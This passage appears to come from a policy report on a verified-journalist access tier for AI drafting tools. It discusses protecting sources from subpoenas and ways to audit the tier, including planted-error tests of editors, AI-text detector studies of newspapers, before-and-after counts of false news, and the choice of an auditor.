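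The review condition conflicts with early deletion, because an auditor can't inspect records that no longer exist. A newspaper could keep a record without the text, containing only the reviewer's name, the time, the number of changes and a hash, which is a short code that software calculates from a document. Altering even one word changes the hash, so if the newspaper later produced the draft, the auditor could check that it was the same one. This would keep the valuation out of the audit file. The record would still show who was working on which evening and, like any review record, it couldn't prove that the reviewer read carefully.

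A developer could also avoid learning who the reporter is. A press council, or the newspaper itself, could check her credentials and issue a code that shows the developer only that she qualifies. A prosecutor would then need records from two organisations to connect her to a prompt. That would be harder but still possible, particularly if the draft appeared under her byline the next morning.

Contracts can require the developer to warn a newspaper about a subpoena before complying, which gives the newspaper time to object. But as *The Trump administration is subpoenaing journalists to reveal sources* points out, a court can add a gag order that forbids the developer to tell anyone, even if its contract requires a warning. The Justice Department's policy on obtaining journalists' records also applies to records held by other companies, according to JD Supra's *Media Organizations Face New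 Risks from DOJ*. The policy's current version protects a narrower range of newsgathering than before, though, and the department can change it again.

Fjell-Ljom runs models from the French company Mistral on its own computer, which sends nothing to external services. Vold says one reason is to protect sources and internal documents. The model also stays the same until the paper replaces it. Local models aren't always as strong, so staff have to test which is good enough for each task. The paper received a grant of 276,000 kroner for an AI project.

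The authorities can also seize a computer in the newsroom. FBI agents searched a Washington Post reporter's home in January 2026 and seized several of her devices. Congress has banned some searches of the press, but not all of them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A newspaper that owns the computer at least finds out when someone takes it. A newspaper that runs its own model also doesn't need a developer's tier for ordinary drafting, so newspapers with the most sensitive sources may be the least likely to join.

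Most newsrooms will probably rely on a simpler rule and keep confidential material out of the model. Hare, in a newsletter for the journalism institute Poynter, passes on the advice that newsrooms should learn how long their outside tools keep documents and how the companies behind them would respond to a subpoena. For the car park story, the reporter could let the model draft the account of the public meeting and write the paragraphs about the valuation herself. She would lose a little of the half-hour. She would also have to remember the rule at a quarter to six, and notice that a date or an unusual phrase can identify someone as surely as a name.

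She also can't control what the official did before contacting her. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, tells them in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* not to use chatbots at all. If he had asked one whether leaking a valuation was legal, the record would be in his own account, which the newspaper's precautions don't cover.

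## How to test whether the tier works

A five-person newspaper that spends about $21,000 a year on a tier will want to know whether the tier works. That could mean that the developer admits journalists and keeps out impostors, that reviewers catch the model's errors, or that the public sees less false news. A tier could achieve one of these without the others. For instance, a developer might check every credential perfectly while CopyCop kept filling its sites from its own servers.

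Each claim therefore needs its own test. Somebody also has to decide in advance what would count as failure, because almost any result can be made to look encouraging afterwards. The thresholds here are only examples:

| Claim | Test | Measure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer admits journalists and keeps out impostors | Authorised test applicants, plus a recheck of rejections | Share of impostors admitted; share of journalists rejected | More than 10% of impostors get in, or more than 5% of any group of journalists don't |
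| Reviewers catch the model's errors | Errors planted in drafts, plus a check of published stories | Share of planted errors caught; share of published stories with an invented detail | Reviewers catch clearly fewer than 80% of planted errors |
| The public sees less false news | A count before and after, whichever model wrote the stories | Total false stories, and how many people they reach | The total doesn't fall compared with places that have no tier |

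### Test applicants

Airports already test their checkpoints by sending people through with prohibited items. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1,200 of these covert tests at one European airport. Security officers found the item in about 79% of them.

A developer could recruit test applicants in much the same way. Some would be real journalists, including freelancers and exiled editors. Others would make false claims. One might claim to own a newspaper that he made up, and another might submit articles after replacing the real author's name with her own, as Margaux Blanchard did. The staff who assess applications wouldn't know which ones were tests. The developer would authorise the testers in writing. They would use their own passports because forging one is a crime even for a test, so the test can't measure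 how well the developer spots forged documents.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 200 of them are impostors. The developer's check stops 90% of the impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of the journalists:

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 journalists | 9,310 | 490 |
| 200 impostors | 20 | 180 |

Journalists make up 490 of the 670 rejections, or 73%, because far more journalists than impostors applied. If the developer announced that it had blocked 670 suspicious applicants, most of them would be journalists it had rejected by mistake. The 20 impostors admitted are only about one in 470 of the people with access, but 20 accounts with no limit on drafts could produce a great many false stories.

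In reality, nobody would know that there were 200 impostors. The developer could use test applicants to estimate only the two error rates, and only roughly. If it stopped 45 of 50 false test applicants, the 95% interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) would run from about 79% to 96%. At those rates, between nine and 43 of 200 impostors would get in.

An average can also obscure differences in who gets rejected. Suppose 8,000 of the journalists are on staff and 1,800 are freelancers. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of the staff and 23% of the freelancers has an overall error rate of about 5%. It would fail the standard above only if the test applicants included enough freelancers to reveal the problem.

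Appeals are an easier source of evidence, but a biased one. If 100 of the 490 rejected journalists appeal and 80 of them win, the developer has found 80 of its mistakes. The other 410 are still locked out, and 390 of them never appealed. The freelancer may have decided that a second form wasn't worth an evening. Few appeals can mean that the check is accurate or that people think appealing is hopeless.

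Rechecking a random sample of all rejections, appealed or not, would be fairer. In this example, a careful recheck of 100 rejections would find about 73 journalists. Neither appeals nor rechecks cover the 20 impostors who got in, so the developer needs the false test applicants.

### Errors planted in drafts

A seeded-error test places known errors in drafts to see how many the reviewers catch, and removes them before publication. Airports do something similar with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags. When an officer spots something and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether it planted the threat. If it did, the officer has to examine the bag again without the added picture.

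A tester might take a machine-written draft of a council story and add a quote that isn't in the reporter's notes. The tester records the change and sends the draft to the editor as usual. Once the editor has approved or corrected the draft, the tester tells her about the quote, and she reads the story again without it. She needs the second reading because she might have found the planted quote, felt she had done her job, and missed a real error two paragraphs later.

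Removing the planted error needs the most care. A software search for the planted sentence won't find it if the editor has shortened it without noticing that it is false. The story should therefore stay locked until the tester has checked by hand that the error is gone, which makes the method unsuitable for breaking news. Testers also shouldn't plant accusations of wrongdoing against real people, because drafts can leak.

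Planted errors are useful only if catching them predicts catching real ones. Buser and colleagues studied this at airports, using nearly 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 officers over four years. Officers who caught more planted images also tended to do better in covert tests with smuggled items. But they caught a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, probably because some of the images are unrealistic and easy to spot. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which officers judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

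A newsroom's score would probably be too high for the same reason. A person inventing a fake quote may make it clumsier than a model would. Testers could instead reuse errors that a model made and an editor caught, and retire any that everyone spots. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) similarly recommended that airports use a large collection of threats that represents the real ones.

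The tester should also count the genuine quotes the editor removes, because an editor who cut every quote would catch every planted one. Buser and colleagues had no equivalent figure for harmless bags, so they couldn't tell whether the best officers were more perceptive or just more suspicious.

Planting errors may itself improve review, since people are better at finding things that turn up more often. If 2% of drafts already contain an invented quote and the tester adds one to another 3%, the editor sees invented quotes in 5% of drafts instead of 2%. The benefit may disappear when the tests stop, so a newsroom that passes shouldn't assume it would still pass months later.

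### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so if the developer requires 80%, the newsroom has neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. Catching 27 or fewer would be a clear failure and 37 or more a clear pass, while anything in between would call for more tests. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points either way would take about 290 planted errors.

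A national newsroom that drafts 600 stories a month and plants errors in 3% of them would reach 40 drafts with planted errors in a little over two months. The five-person paper, with 60 drafts a month, would need nearly two years. Small papers could pool their results, as Hofer and Schwaninger advised for airport data, but a pooled result might hide one paper that had stopped checking.

Judging individual editors takes far more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per officer were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the threats weren't too easy. If a low score has consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a higher standard, which took an average of 214 planted threats to meet. If 3% of an editor's drafts contained planted errors, she would have to review more than 7,000 drafts to see 214 of them, and the national newsroom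 produces only about that many drafts in a year. Developers and newspapers should use the test to judge how a newsroom reviews drafts, not to rank its editors.

### Published stories and editing records

A catch rate doesn't show how many errors reach readers, because that also depends on how many the model makes. To estimate how many get published, an auditor could choose published stories at random and compare every claim with the reporter's notes and recordings.

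Suppose the auditor checks 300 stories and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate roughly one in 20 samples of 300 stories would contain no errors. For the national newsroom, 1% would mean six flawed stories a month. This assumes that the auditor catches every error. At 37.5 minutes a story, her work would take about 190 hours and cost $7,500, which is a lot to pay to learn only that the rate is probably no more than 1%.

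Edit logs and time stamps are a poor substitute, though developers may be tempted to use them because they are cheap to collect. A log can show that an editor had the council draft open for 38 minutes and made 14 changes, but not whether she played the recording. All 14 changes may have been to commas, and a draft with no changes may have been correct. Even time actually spent looking is a poor measure, as the circuit-board experiment showed. Editors who know that a developer counts minutes also have a reason to leave the window open.

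Review logs are better at showing that no proper review took place, since nobody can check 25 claims in 20 seconds. A newsroom that plants errors in drafts could also test whether its logs are informative by comparing the time editors spend on a draft with how often they catch the planted error. If the two are unrelated, the developer has little reason to keep collecting the times.

### AI-text detectors and American newspapers

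A detector is a program that estimates from wording alone whether a model wrote a text. It needs only the published article, so an outsider can run it on thousands of newspapers without asking permission.

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

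They then looked by hand at 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

Two of the study's authors created Pangram, so its accuracy needs independent support. Among 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone had access to ChatGPT, it flagged five, or 0.1%. If it wrongly flags human-written news articles at the same rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles were false alarms, too few to change the total much. GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same label as Pangram to 98% of a sample that Pangram had labeled human, but to only 78% of a sample that Pangram had labeled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think the detectors disagree mostly because they treat text that mixes human and AI writing differently.

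They also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and five of those labelled human. One flagged story, about a meeting of a board of commissioners, contained quotes that they couldn't find in the transcript, though many resembled what people had said. In another, a newspaper that prints twice a week reported that it printed five times a week.

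It is hard to believe that an attentive colleague read that last story. But the study can't show how much of the difference between 41 and five is due to AI, because papers that rely heavily on it may also have fewer editors. With only 100 articles in each group, the true figure for AI-generated articles could be from about 32% to 51%.

By June 2026, the team had added articles published up to 12 June and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, according to AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), a page on the project's website. The announcement did not include a new overall share, so the 9% figure still refers to the summer of 2025.

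In a smaller analysis, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) ran Pangram on 310 guest columns that the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal had published over about a month. Pangram labelled ten as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written.

One of the ten was by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. He told Albergotti that the essay was based on his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine some arguments and check the grammar. He also said that the Washington Post had edited it several times. If so, Pangram scored the essay as 100% AI even after repeated review by editors.

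A New York Times essay published in November 2026 raises the same problem, though the facts are more disputed. Harrison Dupré (2026) ran the essay through the detector Pangram herself and confirmed, in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, that it attributed more than 70% of the text to AI. The psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, who wrote the essay, denies using AI and says the paper's editors took it through several rounds of revision. Pangram classified essays he wrote in the 2010s as human, which counts somewhat against him, though he says his style has changed. Whether he or the detector is wrong about the use of AI, the score does not show whether anyone reviewed the essay.

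If an editor checks every quote against the recording but leaves the wording alone, the published text will still look machine-written, while a reporter's own story will look human even if she copied a false quote into it from a chatbot. Russell and colleagues also found an article that Pangram labelled human but that contained an apparently AI-written quote. They suspect the reporter received it in that form. If so, the quote was machine-written but not invented, since the speaker had approved the words.

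An auditor can still use detectors to decide where to look. Suppose a newspaper declares 60 machine drafts a month and Pangram flags 200 of its stories. The auditor should ask about the other 140, though some may have an innocent explanation, such as a reporter who uses a model to tidy her English.

### Counting false news before and after

A developer is likely to report the number of accounts it bans first, because it already has that number. Suppose it bans 100 accounts for running fake news sites in the year before the tier and 40 in the year after. The operators may have given up, but they may also have moved to models they run themselves, borrowed verified accounts, or learned to hide. The developer may also have assigned fewer people to look for them. A rise would be just as ambiguous. Anthropic can now act on suspicion alone, which could increase its bans even if misuse stayed the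 same.

A better measure counts false stories wherever they come from. Suppose that investigators could trace each story to a model:

| False stories a month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the developer's model | 1,000 | 400 |
| Written with other models | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,900 |

The developer could truthfully report a 60% fall in its own count of false stories even though the public saw only 5% fewer. Using the other models as a comparison group would make the error worse. The developer's count fell by 600 while the others' rose by 500, so the usual calculation would show that the tier reduced false stories by 1,100 a month. But the tier caused most of that rise, because operators it turned away switched to the other models.

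The test has to compare groups of readers rather than groups of models. A developer could introduce the tier in different languages at different times, in random order. It might restrict news drafting in Danish and Czech in January, and in Swedish and Slovak in July. Researchers would count false stories in all four languages for at least a year beforehand, then compare how the counts for the two pairs change between January and July.

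This design could also give misleading results. Because the tier doesn't restrict translation, an operator could draft a story in Swedish and translate it into Danish, making the tier look weaker than it would be once it covered every language. Or he might target Swedes instead of Danes, which would make the tier look stronger. With only four languages, an early election in Denmark could outweigh any effect of the tier. Twenty languages would be better, although the researchers would need people who could read them all.

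Whoever counts the stories has to search equally hard before and after the tier is introduced, and in every language, or the counts will reflect how hard they searched. Investigators should also estimate how many people the stories reached, because a network can publish thousands of filler articles that nobody reads.

Researchers can't replace this work with a detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) describes how the Pew Research Center tried to measure AI text across the English-language web by running an open version of Pangram on almost half a million pages from the past five years. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, and the share has been rising since late 2022.

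A series that starts before ChatGPT is useful, but it counts an accurate automated weather report and leaves out a lie typed by hand, so a tier could halve the amount of false news without visibly changing the 10%. Detectors also have trouble with translated text. When Russell and colleagues machine-translated 300 articles into 12 languages, the average AI score fell by 13 percentage points. A network that drafts in English and then translates would therefore be harder to detect in the countries it targets.

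The misuse test will most likely be inconclusive. If the number of false stories in a language normally varies between 20 and 60 a month, a 10% fall won't be detectable for years. A developer should say this before the test begins, because people are likely to read an unclear result as confirming what they already think of the tier.

### Choosing an auditor

Somebody has to run these tests, and the candidates differ in what they stand to gain and in what they would see:

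| Auditor | Independence | Confidential material it would see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low, because it sells the tier and newspapers report on it | Applications and prompts, which it already has; notes and recordings if it also checks review |
| Press council | Independent of the developer, less so of its member newspapers | Notes and recordings for sampled stories |
| Regulator | No commercial interest, but possible pressure from the government | Potentially everything, including material that identifies sources |
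| Outside researchers | High, if neither the developer nor the newspapers can veto their results | Published stories and anonymised test results; account data only by agreement |

The developer is the cheapest choice for testing review, but also the worst. It would have to ask for reporters' notes, and it may already hold their prompts under their legal names. It also has a reason to be lenient with newspapers that pay well and strict with those that criticise it. The admission test still needs the developer, because only the developer can authorise test applicants and supply a list of rejections.

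A press council is better placed to review reporters' notes, since its staff understand why a reporter might have to protect a source. The European Commission's guidelines on media declarations describe such bodies as operating "in full independence from state, political and commercial interests". That independence is an ideal, since newspapers often fund the councils that judge them. A council that planted errors in its members' drafts might therefore prefer errors that are easy to catch.

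British airports offer a partial solution. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the UK regulates the planting of threats in images of cabin baggage, and QinetiQ has supported the scheme for more than 20 years. The company creates and manages the planted images, so the airports don't choose their own test. Similarly, an outside group could write the planted errors for newspapers, and a press council could handle the confidential notes and report only totals.

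A regulator could compel newspapers to cooperate, which nobody else on the list can do. But a government that wanted to find a source would then need to pressure only one office. It would be reasonable to give regulators the results but not the notes.

Outside researchers are best suited to run the misuse test, because most of the evidence is already public. They could also submit the test applications and choose which stories the press council checks. Their funding should come from a fund that no single company controls, and their contract should let them publish an unfavourable result. The European Commission encourages platforms to consider publishing a list of the organisations that help them review declarations, and a developer could likewise publish the names of its auditors and who paid them.

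Newspapers would probably insist that the test leave out stories that depend on confidential sources. But mistakes can do the most harm in those stories, and the Sacramento Bee's article about allegations from anonymous women was one such story. An editor who already knew the sources could plant errors in those drafts herself and report how many her colleagues caught, though the auditor would have to take her word for it.
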